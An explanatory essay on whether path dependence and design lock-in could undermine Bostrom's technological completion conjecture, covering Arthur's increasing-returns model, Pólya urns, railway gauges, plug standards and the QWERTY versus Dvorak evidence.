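# Path dependence, design lock-in and the limits of technological completion

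## What does the technological completion conjecture claim, and how could a dominant design limit it?

The technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). A capability is something a technology lets people do, such as flying or generating electricity from fission. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone yet knows how to make it.

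Economic history gives us a reason to doubt the conjecture. Industries often settle on one way of doing something and keep it for generations, while workable alternatives go undeveloped. If this can last permanently, the conjecture may be false, or it may be true but matter less than it seems to. The answer depends largely on what the conjecture covers.

### The wording

Bostrom does not define "important" or "basic" when he states the conjecture. In a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gave a looser version in which people will eventually develop "all possible general useful technologies" unless civilization collapses. "Useful" seems to correspond to "important", and "general" to "basic". On that reading, "important" excludes abilities that hardly anyone would have reason to want, and "basic" excludes very specific ones. Crossing an ocean in a day is a basic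 capability, but crossing it in a day in a steam-driven aircraft is too specific to count. The line between basic and specific capabilities is vague, and much will depend on where it is drawn.

Paraphrases tend to omit both words. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which makes it much bolder and easier to doubt.

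The conjecture applies only if development does not cease. Extinction would end development, and so would a worldwide and permanent decision to stop. Bostrom thinks such a decision unlikely because enough people would have to become unwilling to go on, no country or underground movement could be left free to continue, and the ban would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) again judged it unrealistic to halt technological development altogether, since inventive activity would have to almost stop everywhere.

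The clause concerns research as a whole, so an industry does not trigger it by dropping one line of work while the rest of science carries on. A defender of the conjecture therefore cannot excuse a missing capability by pointing out that nobody is working on it. The conjecture implies that somebody eventually will, or that the capability will be obtained some other way.

### Why Bostrom finds it plausible

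Bostrom's main reason is that short-term choices about research should affect when a capability arrives, not whether it does. He says a neglected capability could still arrive because another technology provides it indirectly, or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". In a footnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box, which stands for all the basic capabilities that technology could provide. The way one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the box will fill if one keeps pouring.

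Bostrom gives a further reason when he discusses whether technology might level off. He argues that if a hard problem breaks down into steps that are each feasible, its difficulty explains a long wait but not a permanent failure. He allows that the argument would fail for systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error, or from parts tested separately. But he doubts that such barriers would block every route to a radically more advanced condition.

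The sand analogy assumes that research effort spreads out, as sand slides off a heap that gets too steep. Research effort may instead collect where it already is, because that is where the trained people, the tools and the customers are. The argument still works if the favoured line of research runs out of room, since further effort would then have to go elsewhere, like sand in a box once the heap reaches the lid. It also works if a few people always keep making the "tiny effort" on other lines, but neither condition is guaranteed.

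Bostrom introduces the conjecture as a bolder version of the expectation that people will obtain *most* important basic capabilities. He does not present it as proved, and he invites readers who like the general idea to look for exceptions.

### Dominant designs and lock-in

A dominant design is the design that most makers and users of a technology have settled on. The idea comes from William Abernathy and James Utterback's work on the car industry in the 1970s. Murmann and Frenken (2006) show in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* that later scholars have used the term in several ways. Anderson and Tushman, for example, counted a design as dominant only if it took more than half of new sales or installations and kept that share for at least four years. A rival design is a feasible way to serve the same purpose, but few people use it or nobody has developed it.

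Path dependence is one explanation of how a design comes to dominate. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes, and not simply on current conditions. Choices made for temporary reasons can persist after those reasons are gone. This may lead to lock-in, where each user or maker would lose more than they gain by leaving the dominant design. Economists have formal models of how this happens, but disagree about how often the result is bad.

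The wall socket is an everyday example. Countries electrified separately, when few people carried appliances across borders, and each settled on its own plugs. Attempts to agree on a common standard stalled during the Second World War. By the 1950s, according to *Safety of world plugs and sockets* from the Estonian standards body EVS, a change would have meant replacing billions of sockets and appliances. A plug has to fit its socket, so nobody gains by changing one without the other. In 1986 the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard meant for household plugs worldwide. In *Domestic Plugs and Sockets*, the online Museum of Plugs and Sockets names only two countries that have moved to adopt it, Brazil and South Africa, and expects the change to take decades even there.

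Lock-in of this sort challenges some versions of the completion conjecture more than others. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) assumes that people will realize any technology physics permits if they invest enough in it. A design that goes unfunded because of lock-in doesn't contradict that assumption. But Takahashi also assumes that someone will realize every permitted technology whose expected benefits would repay an economically rational investment. Lock-in does challenge this second assumption, because a better plug might benefit everyone once everyone had it without repaying anyone who moved first.

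### Capabilities and designs

The technological completion conjecture concerns capabilities, and a design is only one way of providing a capability. Plug standards, for example, fix a design, but nobody lacks electricity because of them.

Bostrom grants that technological history may have forks at which it could have gone either way, leading to quite different kinds of technological systems. The economist Matt Clancy, borrowing a question that Stephen Jay Gould asked about the evolution of life, imagines a parallel world whose history diverged from ours soon after humans evolved. He wonders whether its people would have steam engines and computers or machines that work on principles alien to us. Someone who accepts the conjecture can answer that their machines might look very strange but, given enough time, would let people do the same important things.

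The conjecture requires that, for each important basic capability, people eventually develop at least one of the possible technologies that could provide it. A design that is never built therefore refutes the conjecture only if no other technology could provide the same capability, or if lock-in also keeps out all the alternatives. Lock-in could exclude them all because the designs that could provide a given capability may resemble one another and share the same disadvantages in the market.

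The disuse of a rival design does not refute the conjecture either. In Bostrom's broad sense, technology is useful information that people can pass on, so the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors rather than the tractors themselves. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. A rival design that engineers understand, have tested and could manufacture next year is therefore no counterexample, even if no customer ever buys it. A counterexample would require that people never acquire the ability to make the design.

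### Three objections of unequal strength

The weakest objection from lock-in, which we can call the design objection, is that people will never build some feasible designs. This is almost certainly correct, since there are far more ways to make an engine or a plug than anyone will ever try, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture.

The much stronger capability objection is that people never obtain some important basic capabilities even though research continues. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, which is the capability objection, or on one that is physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try.

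The property objection falls between these two. It is that a capability may arrive, but never in a form that has some property people value, such as being safe or open to checking. Suppose people build machines that can do any intellectual work, but never build one whose reasoning a person can check. Whether the conjecture has failed depends on what counts as the capability. If the capability is general AI, then people have it, and being checkable is a feature of designs nobody built, so this is the design objection again. If "a general AI whose reasoning can be checked" is an important capability of its own, then people never got it, so this is the capability objection and the conjecture is false.

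Murmann and Frenken point out a difficulty in research on dominant designs, which is that whether two designs count as the same depends on how closely one looks. The answer can range from no two artifacts being alike, at the finest level of detail, to all of them being alike at the coarsest. Abernathy, for example, treated the internal combustion engine as the dominant design in cars when it beat steam and electricity, and later treated the V-8 as the dominant design among combustion engines.

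The same problem arises in describing capabilities. If a capability's description can include every property people value, "drawing power through the 1986 international plug" becomes a capability, and any unbuilt design refutes the conjecture. If it can include none of them, hardly anything could refute the conjecture, because even an aircraft that took off reliably but could not land would count as providing air travel.

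A workable test is whether one can state the property as something it lets people do, without describing the machinery. Murmann and Frenken report a similar distinction from earlier work by Saviotti and Metcalfe, between the "service characteristics" of a technology and the "technical characteristics" of its inner workings. "An AI made of rules that a person can read" describes machinery, and so belongs with designs. "Being able to establish, before handing a power grid to an AI, that it will never shut the grid down" describes something people could do and would badly want, so it has a good claim to be important. Whether it is *basic* is less clear, since it combines competence and assurance. The test does not settle every case, but it stops either side from winning through its choice of words.

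The conjecture also has no deadline, so it would be true even if the checkable form came centuries after the uncheckable one. Bostrom argues that the order of arrival can be important even if people are bound to develop every technology they can, because protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against. In the extreme case, an unsafe form comes first and ends civilization. Research then stops, so the escape clause applies and the conjecture is not refuted, even though the checkable form never arrives.

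### Deep learning

The property objection matters most in artificial intelligence, where one design dominates: deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a computer program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple mathematical function to the sum and passes the answer on. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. In training, the network receives an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and outputs a prediction. A procedure then measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. After an enormous number of repetitions the network predicts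 well, and the same weights can also be used for translation, programming or conversation.

Engineers write a network's training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows. Those rules are spread over what may be billions of weights, and someone who can read every weight may still be unable to tell why the network gave a certain answer. In a traditional program, by contrast, a person wrote each step and usually had a reason for it.

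Machine intelligence may be hard to follow only when it is built with deep learning. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) makes a similar point about training data, that some present limits of AI may be incidental to one model paradigm and matter less in the future. This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that people can leave the paradigm.

### What would count as evidence

One design is enough to support the design objection if engineers had good reason to think it feasible and nobody took it up while the dominant design prospered. Feasibility is hard to establish because nobody can test a machine that does not exist. Bostrom recommends what Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and known physical laws to work out the properties of systems that nobody can yet build. He concedes that it will not always give a definite answer.

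The capability objection requires much more: people must want the capability, it must be possible, no other route to it can be in sight, and there must be some reason to expect the neglect to last. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of technologies that people have not pursued despite incentives, and it shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once. The list includes genetically modified crops and fracking only for some countries, so the capability exists elsewhere. Airships lost favour, but people still fly in aeroplanes. Human genetic engineering is a better candidate, though it is held back largely by law and moral objections, not by a rival design with more users. A capability that people once had and could not recover would be stronger evidence, because we would know it was possible.

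Evidence for the property objection has to show that the dominant design cannot acquire the missing property by revision. Locked-in designs can sometimes be improved this way. National plug standards stayed incompatible, but the Museum of Plugs and Sockets records that committees added safety features step by step as they revised each standard, so users got safer plugs without switching designs. In AI, the objection would gain support if researchers kept failing to make large neural networks checkable, while a checkable rival design came close to matching them on the same tasks after receiving only a small share of the money and talent. If the rival still lagged far behind after comparable investment, that would suggest instead that checkability is hard to combine with strong performance in any design.

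## How can a design win and stay dominant without being the best?

A worse design can win if each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Alfred Marshall saw in the nineteenth century that if several firms' costs keep falling as they grow, one of them should end up with the whole industry. He could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Under increasing returns, knowing what customers want and what each firm can do is not enough to predict the winner.

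### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the start of such a competition in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), contains the same basic model. Two technologies, A and B, are replacing an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must make an immediate and permanent choice. Half are R-adopters, who prefer A if all else is equal, and half are S-adopters, who prefer B. Arthur calls their order of arrival random only because an observer cannot know when each old machine will fail.

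Suppose that *n*<sub>A</sub> people have already chosen A and *n*<sub>B</sub> have chosen B. The next adopter's payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R$ is what an R-adopter would get from A if nobody had chosen it yet, and $r$ is what each earlier adoption adds. The other letters work the same way. R-adopters start out preferring A, so $a_R$ is greater than $b_R$, and for S-adopters $b_S$ is greater than $a_S$.

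S-adopters abandon their preference and take A when

$$a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Whether S-adopters switch to A depends only on A's lead over B, not on the size of the market. They switch once that lead exceeds their initial preference for B divided by the value to them of one more user of the same design. Likewise, R-adopters abandon A once B leads by more than $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

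In Puffert's numerical example, adapted from Arthur, each type of adopter would at first get 10 from its favourite technology and 8 from the other. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to what it gives adopters, so a lead of 20 adoptions offsets the initial difference of 2. When 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B, S-adopters, who initially prefer B, get 16 from either. If A gains one more user, S-adopters start choosing it too.

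Until that happens, each new adopter is equally likely to be an R-adopter, who raises A's lead by one, or an S-adopter, who lowers it by one. A's lead therefore follows a random walk, like the running score in a coin-tossing game. If indifferent adopters keep to their first preference, the walk ends when either side leads by 21. From then on both types choose the leader, so the lead can only grow.

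The walk eventually ends in lock-in with probability one. Wherever it stands, a run of 21 arrivals of the right type would be enough to finish it. The chance of such a run is always about one in two million, so the chance that the contest is still open after $k$ batches of 21 arrivals is at most $(1 - 1/2^{21})^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Lock-in tends to come much sooner than this bound suggests, after 441 (21 × 21) adoptions on average.

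If we ignore rounding, the chance that A wins from a level start is

$$\frac{s(a_R - b_R)}{s(a_R - b_R) + r(b_S - a_S)}.$$

A design is more likely to win if its supporters prefer it more strongly, but it can still lose. In the example, A's chance of winning is one half. If R-adopters preferred A by 6 instead of 2, they would keep choosing it until B led by 60, and A's chance would rise to about three in four.

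Lock-in doesn't happen if adoption makes a technology *less* attractive, as when builders of hydroelectric dams use up the best sites. Adopters then move away from whichever technology gets too far ahead, and in Arthur's model the two technologies each end up with half the market, whatever order adopters arrive in.

Lock-in also makes small taxes and subsidies ineffective. When A has 200 users and B has 100, an S-adopter in the example gets a payoff of 28 from A and 20 from B. A subsidy of less than 8 for choosing B won't change that adopter's choice, and the subsidy needed grows each time someone else chooses A.

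### When everyone would have been better off with the loser

In the example so far, neither technology is simply better, because the two types of adopter disagree. Arthur used another example to show that a market can settle on a technology that is eventually worse for everyone. This time all adopters have the same payoffs:

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
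|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter takes A because it offers 10 and B offers 4. This makes A slightly better for the next adopter, who takes it too, and nobody ever chooses B. After 50 adoptions, A offers 15 and B still offers 4, although B would have offered 19 if the same people had chosen it.

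If each column gives the payoff to each of the next ten adopters, 100 adopters get a total of 1,450 from A and would have got 1,750 from B. With 70 adopters the totals are equal, and with fewer, A gives the higher total. Whether choosing A was a mistake therefore depends partly on how many more people will adopt, which the early adopters may have no way of knowing.

Luck doesn't affect the outcome in this example, because the result is the same whatever order users arrive in. The problem is that early users of B would improve it for later users, but nobody pays them to do so.

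Arthur's results depend on returns that keep rising. If a technology's payoff levels off because people have nothing left to learn about it, two competing technologies may share the market. They may also share it if users' circumstances differ enough. In cotton spinning, for example, the ring frame and the mule coexisted into the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

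### How strong does the feedback have to be?

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model. An urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The balls represent customers and the colours represent designs, so each new customer picks a design with a probability equal to its current share. In the long run, the share of black balls settles at a value determined by chance, and with this starting mix every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Early draws have a lasting effect, but neither colour's share falls to zero.

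*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies feedback that is weaker or stronger than proportional. In one version, a design with $k$ customers has a weight of $\alpha k^\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the design's own appeal and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. Its chance of winning the next customer is its weight divided by the total weight of all designs. Suppose two designs have 60 and 40 customers, and $\alpha$ is 1 for both. If $\beta$ is 1, the feedback is proportional, and the larger design wins the next customer with probability 60%. If $\beta$ is 2, the weights are 3,600 and 1,600, and the probability is 69%.

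In the long run, equally appealing designs end up with equal shares if $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ is above 1, it is certain that after some point every new customer will choose the same design.

To see why 1 is the dividing line, imagine that each design gains customers at random moments, independently of the others, and that a design with $k$ customers waits an average of $1/k^\beta$ for the next one. If $\beta$ is 2, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is about 1.64. A design would then gain infinitely many customers in a finite time, and once the first design does so, the others gain no more. If $\beta$ is 1, the waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, so no design gains infinitely many customers in a finite time and all of them keep gaining customers.

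The distinction between proportional and stronger feedback also matters when one design is better than the others. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under proportional feedback, the design with the greatest appeal eventually takes almost the whole market, even if it starts far behind. Under stronger feedback the winner remains random, so greater appeal improves a design's chances but a worse one can still win. If feedback grows exponentially and the market is already large, the designs' relative appeal hardly matters and the initial shares determine the winner. Increasing returns therefore have to be strong to protect a worse design indefinitely.

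Customers copying one another can be enough to give one product a monopoly. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, describes a version of Arthur's theory in which each new customer asks a few earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. If 60% of earlier customers own A and a newcomer asks three of them, the newcomer has about a 65% chance of choosing A. A's share therefore tends to rise, and one product almost surely ends up with a monopoly.

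It may also be hard to tell which design is winning. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) covers contests in which monopoly sets in unusually late. In these contests, if the eventual winner has much stronger feedback than its rival, the rival wins most of the early customers and then suddenly wins no more.

### Where increasing returns come from

With experience, makers find cheaper ways to produce a design, and users discover faults that makers can then correct. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once people had experience flying them. This learning by doing can trap even a single user with no one else to coordinate with. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) presents a model in which each technology can become only so productive, so long-run growth requires moving to better ones.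 But the user loses some expertise with each move, and more with a bigger one, so may never switch.

Another source is the network effect, where a design is worth more to each user when others use it. Railway companies have nearly always built to the gauge of the lines they connect with, even when their engineers wanted another. Puffert explains that the most common gauge comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with it there and kept it for steam railways.

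Adoption also attracts complementary equipment and skills. If many people buy electric cars, companies install more chargers, which makes the next electric car more useful. Finally, popular designs benefit from economies of scale. Developing a design costs about the same whether a firm sells a hundred copies or a million, so the development cost per copy is lower for a popular design.

The sources of a design's dominance need not last equally long. Learning may slow down as a design matures, but a network effect can continue after every machine that gave rise to it has been replaced. Railways still use a nineteenth-century gauge, although none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. They replace their equipment in stages, so new wheels have to fit old track.

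In Utterback and Abernathy's account of dominant designs, as summarized in *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), firms first explore several versions of a product. Once a dominant design emerges, they compete mainly on how well they can manufacture it, which favours large firms. A newcomer with a rival design then has to compete with years of accumulated improvements in production. If the rival loses at that stage, its failure is weak evidence about how good it would have become after similar effort.

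### Rivals that nobody tests

Arthur's adopters know how much they would benefit from each technology now. In practice, people are often unsure and may only be able to find out by using it. Robin Cowan's paper "Tortoises and Hares" (1991) addresses this problem. According to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, each trial of a technology in Cowan's model improves its performance in later trials and reduces uncertainty about its merits. In *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the thesis behind the paper, only one technology is in use in each period, so people learn nothing about the other during that time.

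Suppose B is really worth 12 a year and A is worth 10, but the first trial of B goes badly and the chooser lowers their estimate of it to 8. They switch to A, find that it is worth about 10, and get better at using it. They then have little reason to go back to B and discover that it just had a bad year. Someone who overrates a design, however, tends to correct the mistake, because they will use the design and be disappointed.

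A central planner could fund further trials of B, and the thesis assumes that such a planner makes the choice. But each trial means giving up a year of A, and that loss grows as people get better at using A. Even a sensible planner may therefore stop testing B too soon.

### Would somebody profit by fixing it?

Liebowitz and Margolis are the best-known critics of the idea that markets get stuck with bad technologies. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but they separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out to have been worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people could have known about a better outcome and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not. Liebowitz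 and Margolis call such an outcome "remediable". They think only third-degree path dependence would show that a market had failed, and that it should be rare, because anyone who sees the better outcome can make money by bringing it about.

Arthur's second table shows how this could work. Suppose a company owns B, nobody owns A, and the company expects 100 adopters. It can match A's starting payoff of 10 by paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, which costs 90. After the first thirty adopters, B is worth more than 10 to each newcomer, and the company can charge each of them up to the difference, for a total of up to 840. If A has an owner too, the two owners can bid for early adopters, but B's owner can afford to bid more because B will eventually create more value. Arthur left such strategies out of the model by assuming that nobody owned or promoted either technology.

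Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the home video recorder. Some economists cited VHS's victory over Sony's Betamax as a case of the worse technology winning. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, with tapes that recorded for one hour, and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. In 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. In four tests, *Consumer Reports* reviewers preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and found no difference in the other.

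This is good evidence that an early lead can be overturned. It is weaker evidence about neglected designs in general, because both formats had rich companies behind them and buyers could easily see which one recorded for longer.

The chance to profit also shrinks with time. If B's owner arrives after 50 people have chosen A, the next adopter can get 15 from A, so the owner must pay 260 in subsidies before B becomes attractive enough to charge for. The owner will recover this only if at least 84 more adopters come. A company that isn't confident of this, or can't borrow enough, will leave the market as it is.

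Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organizing a change as part of the cost of switching. If bringing all the users together would cost more than the better design is worth to them, the existing outcome is efficient on their view. That is a fair warning to governments, which would have to bear those costs too. But counting costs this way makes third-degree path dependence rare almost by definition, and Puffert reports that the economic historian Paul David thought the category incoherent.

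Remediability is the wrong test for the technological completion conjecture. If nobody develops a good design because nobody realizes how good it is, Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and would not blame the market, but the design would still be missing.

Puffert's main reply is that the cases that interested Arthur and David typically involve poor foresight. An industry may settle on a design before anyone has learned what benefits the alternatives would bring. The history of railway gauges partly supports both sides. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes the reviewer Dan Bogart, who found that Puffert's book on gauges refutes the extreme view that market participants had perfect foresight. But the book also suggests that they understood the feedback and tried to use it to establish the gauges they preferred.

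Foresight may not be enough either, because people can fail to coordinate. Suppose the payoffs in Arthur's second table depend on how many people *eventually* use each technology, as they might with a communications standard. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if everyone knows the table and expects many users, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, meaning that no one would gain by being the only person to choose differently. But everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium. With 90 users of A, each gets 19, and anyone who moves to B alone gets about 4. Even if they would all prefer to move together, they might stay with A because nobody can rely on the others to follow. An owner of B could solve this by guaranteeing early users against loss, but many designs have no such owner.

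Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy depends on someone being able to collect the gains. Kenneth Arrow observes in his foreword to Arthur's book that some of the benefits of increasing returns may go to people other than the producer. Patents help only partly. Arthur notes that latecomers can easily get round a patent on one narrow variant, while a patent on a whole approach, such as steam propulsion, would discourage everyone else from exploring it.

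It is especially hard to charge others for the benefit of having an alternative design in reserve. Klinger and colleagues describe technological diversity as partly a public good, because an actor who invests in preserving it is unlikely to capture all the benefits. A firm that keeps a rival design alive pays for it every year, but if the dominant design turns out to have a serious fault, the firm's competitors can switch to the rival design too.

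## Did the QWERTY keyboard keep out a better one?

The QWERTY keyboard is economists' usual example of a worse design winning. The evidence that it kept out a much better layout is weak, but it may well have kept out a slightly better one.

### From telegraph offices to touch typing

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, and two friends applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key swung a metal arm, called a typebar, up against the underside of the paper. Two typebars that rose in quick succession could jam, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Paul David writes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce these jams. The arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873.

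According to *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010), many of the typewriter's first users were telegraph operators, who had to write down Morse code as fast as it arrived. Yasuoka and Yasuoka therefore call the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down nonsense. They think the operators' needs explain several of the letters' positions. In American Morse, for example, Z sounded much like S followed by E, so an operator often had to hear the next letters before knowing which to type, and having S close to both Z and E helped. The last changes came in 1882, when the company selling Remington's machines moved M and swapped C and X to get round some patents.

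The Yasuokas also doubt that Sholes had a consistent plan to prevent jams. T and H, the most common pair of letters in English, had typebars on opposite sides of the machine's circular basket, but E and R, the next most common pair, were only 16 degrees apart. The economist Neil Kay disagrees. His *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about the layout's origin. His later paper, *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, argues that QWERTY was a creative design and not an accident, since one of its developers went on using the trade secret behind it to look for further improvements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that earlier accounts neglected the inventors' patent strategy.

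The Yasuokas' measurements give Kay a little support. The angles they list imply 44 evenly spaced positions, and none of the thirty most common letter pairs occupied neighbouring ones. But a random arrangement of the letters would have had roughly a one in four chance of separating all thirty pairs.

Kay also claims that QWERTY would win again if we could rerun history. Even if QWERTY suited the machines of the 1870s very well, that would explain why Remington adopted it but not why people kept it once typewriters no longer jammed.

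Buyers had other layouts to choose from. Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had no typebars, and their "Ideal" keyboard put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row, which can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

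### David's explanation

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s. Touch typists memorize where the keys are, so they are fast only on the layout they learned. A typewriter is therefore worth little to an office that can't find people trained on its layout, a dependence David calls technical interrelatedness.

The whole system of machines, typists and typing schools also had economies of scale. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn the layout, and each typist who learned it gave offices slightly more reason to buy the machine. David compares this to the Pólya urn, with feedback strong enough for one layout to take over.

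The third cause was that investment in typing skill was almost irreversible. Typists could not easily retrain, but makers could change their keyboards more and more cheaply, so makers adapted to typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had standardized the industry too early and "on the wrong system".

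The Yasuokas' history complicates this account of many separate choices. In 1893 Remington and four other leading typewriter companies formed a trust, the Union Typewriter Company, and all five adopted QWERTY. The Yasuokas date QWERTY's emergence as the de facto standard to 1898. However, Hammond and Blickensderfer were outside the trust, and their change of keyboard fits David's explanation well.

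### The trials of Dvorak's layout

David relied on the Dvorak layout to show that QWERTY was the wrong system. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented the layout with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. Its middle row has the five main vowels under the left hand and D, H, T, N and S under the right, so that the fingers travel less. Time magazine reported during Dvorak's lifetime that most typewriter manufacturers offered the layout but had sold only 1,000 machines with it.

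David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to the Dvorak layout supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the 1944 report in a Vermont farmhouse, at the headquarters of a group that promoted Dvorak. They describe the report in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine *Reason*.

In the trial, fourteen Navy typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. *The Dvorak Keyboard* (Bigler, 2003) reports that they needed only 52 hours to regain their old speed. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another eighteen typists received extra training on QWERTY, and their speed rose by 28% from 29 words a minute.

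Much of this difference may come from how the Navy measured it. The Navy compared each Dvorak typist's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some early progress as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. That group's real gain may have been over 50%.

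The groups may not have been comparable either. The report does not explain how the Navy chose the typists, and gives dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. Those scores were well above average, so these slow typists might have improved a lot on any keyboard. Dvorak also owned the patent, so he had an interest in the result. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

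Strong ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency (*A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training*, 1956). Ten government typists trained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill trained on their usual keyboard. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that the cost of retraining would never be recovered.

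Dvorak's supporters also question Strong's neutrality. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their claim that Strong had a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the trial. A grudge would not show that the figures are wrong, but repeating the trial would have been valuable because each group had ten people and the organizer had known views.

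Strong's Dvorak typists also had years of QWERTY habits to overcome, so the trial doesn't show how easily a beginner would learn the layout. The evidence about beginners is worse. Dvorak and colleagues claimed that pupils learned the new layout faster, but they compared children at the University of Chicago's laboratory school with students at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests after different amounts of teaching. Even in this comparison, the new layout's advantage seemed to shrink as training went on.

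Later estimates of the difference are small. In 1973, after 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained at most 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither study had a group that spent the same time practising on QWERTY. *Computing the optimal keyboard through a geometric analysis of the English language* (2023) uses a mathematical model instead of human typists. Its best layout for two hands is 3% faster than QWERTY, and its best for one hand is 20% faster.

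### Would one typist gain by switching?

Suppose someone types for two hours a day and switches to a layout that makes them faster by a fraction $g$. The same work now takes $120/(1+g)$ minutes, which saves $120g/(1+g)$ minutes a day. If they do no useful work while retraining, we can calculate how long the savings take to make up for the lost hours.

| Trial | Training | Change from old QWERTY speed | Saved per day | Working days to repay |
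|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster | 51 minutes | 97 |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster | 3 minutes | about 2,050 |
| Oregon State, 1978 | 100 hours | 2.4% slower | none | not repaid at that speed |

On the Western Electric figures, a typist working 240 days a year would need more than eight years to break even. Someone who typed for six hours a day would need just under three years. Both estimates are probably too favourable to Dvorak's layout, because some of the 2.6% gain may have come from practice that would also have helped on QWERTY.

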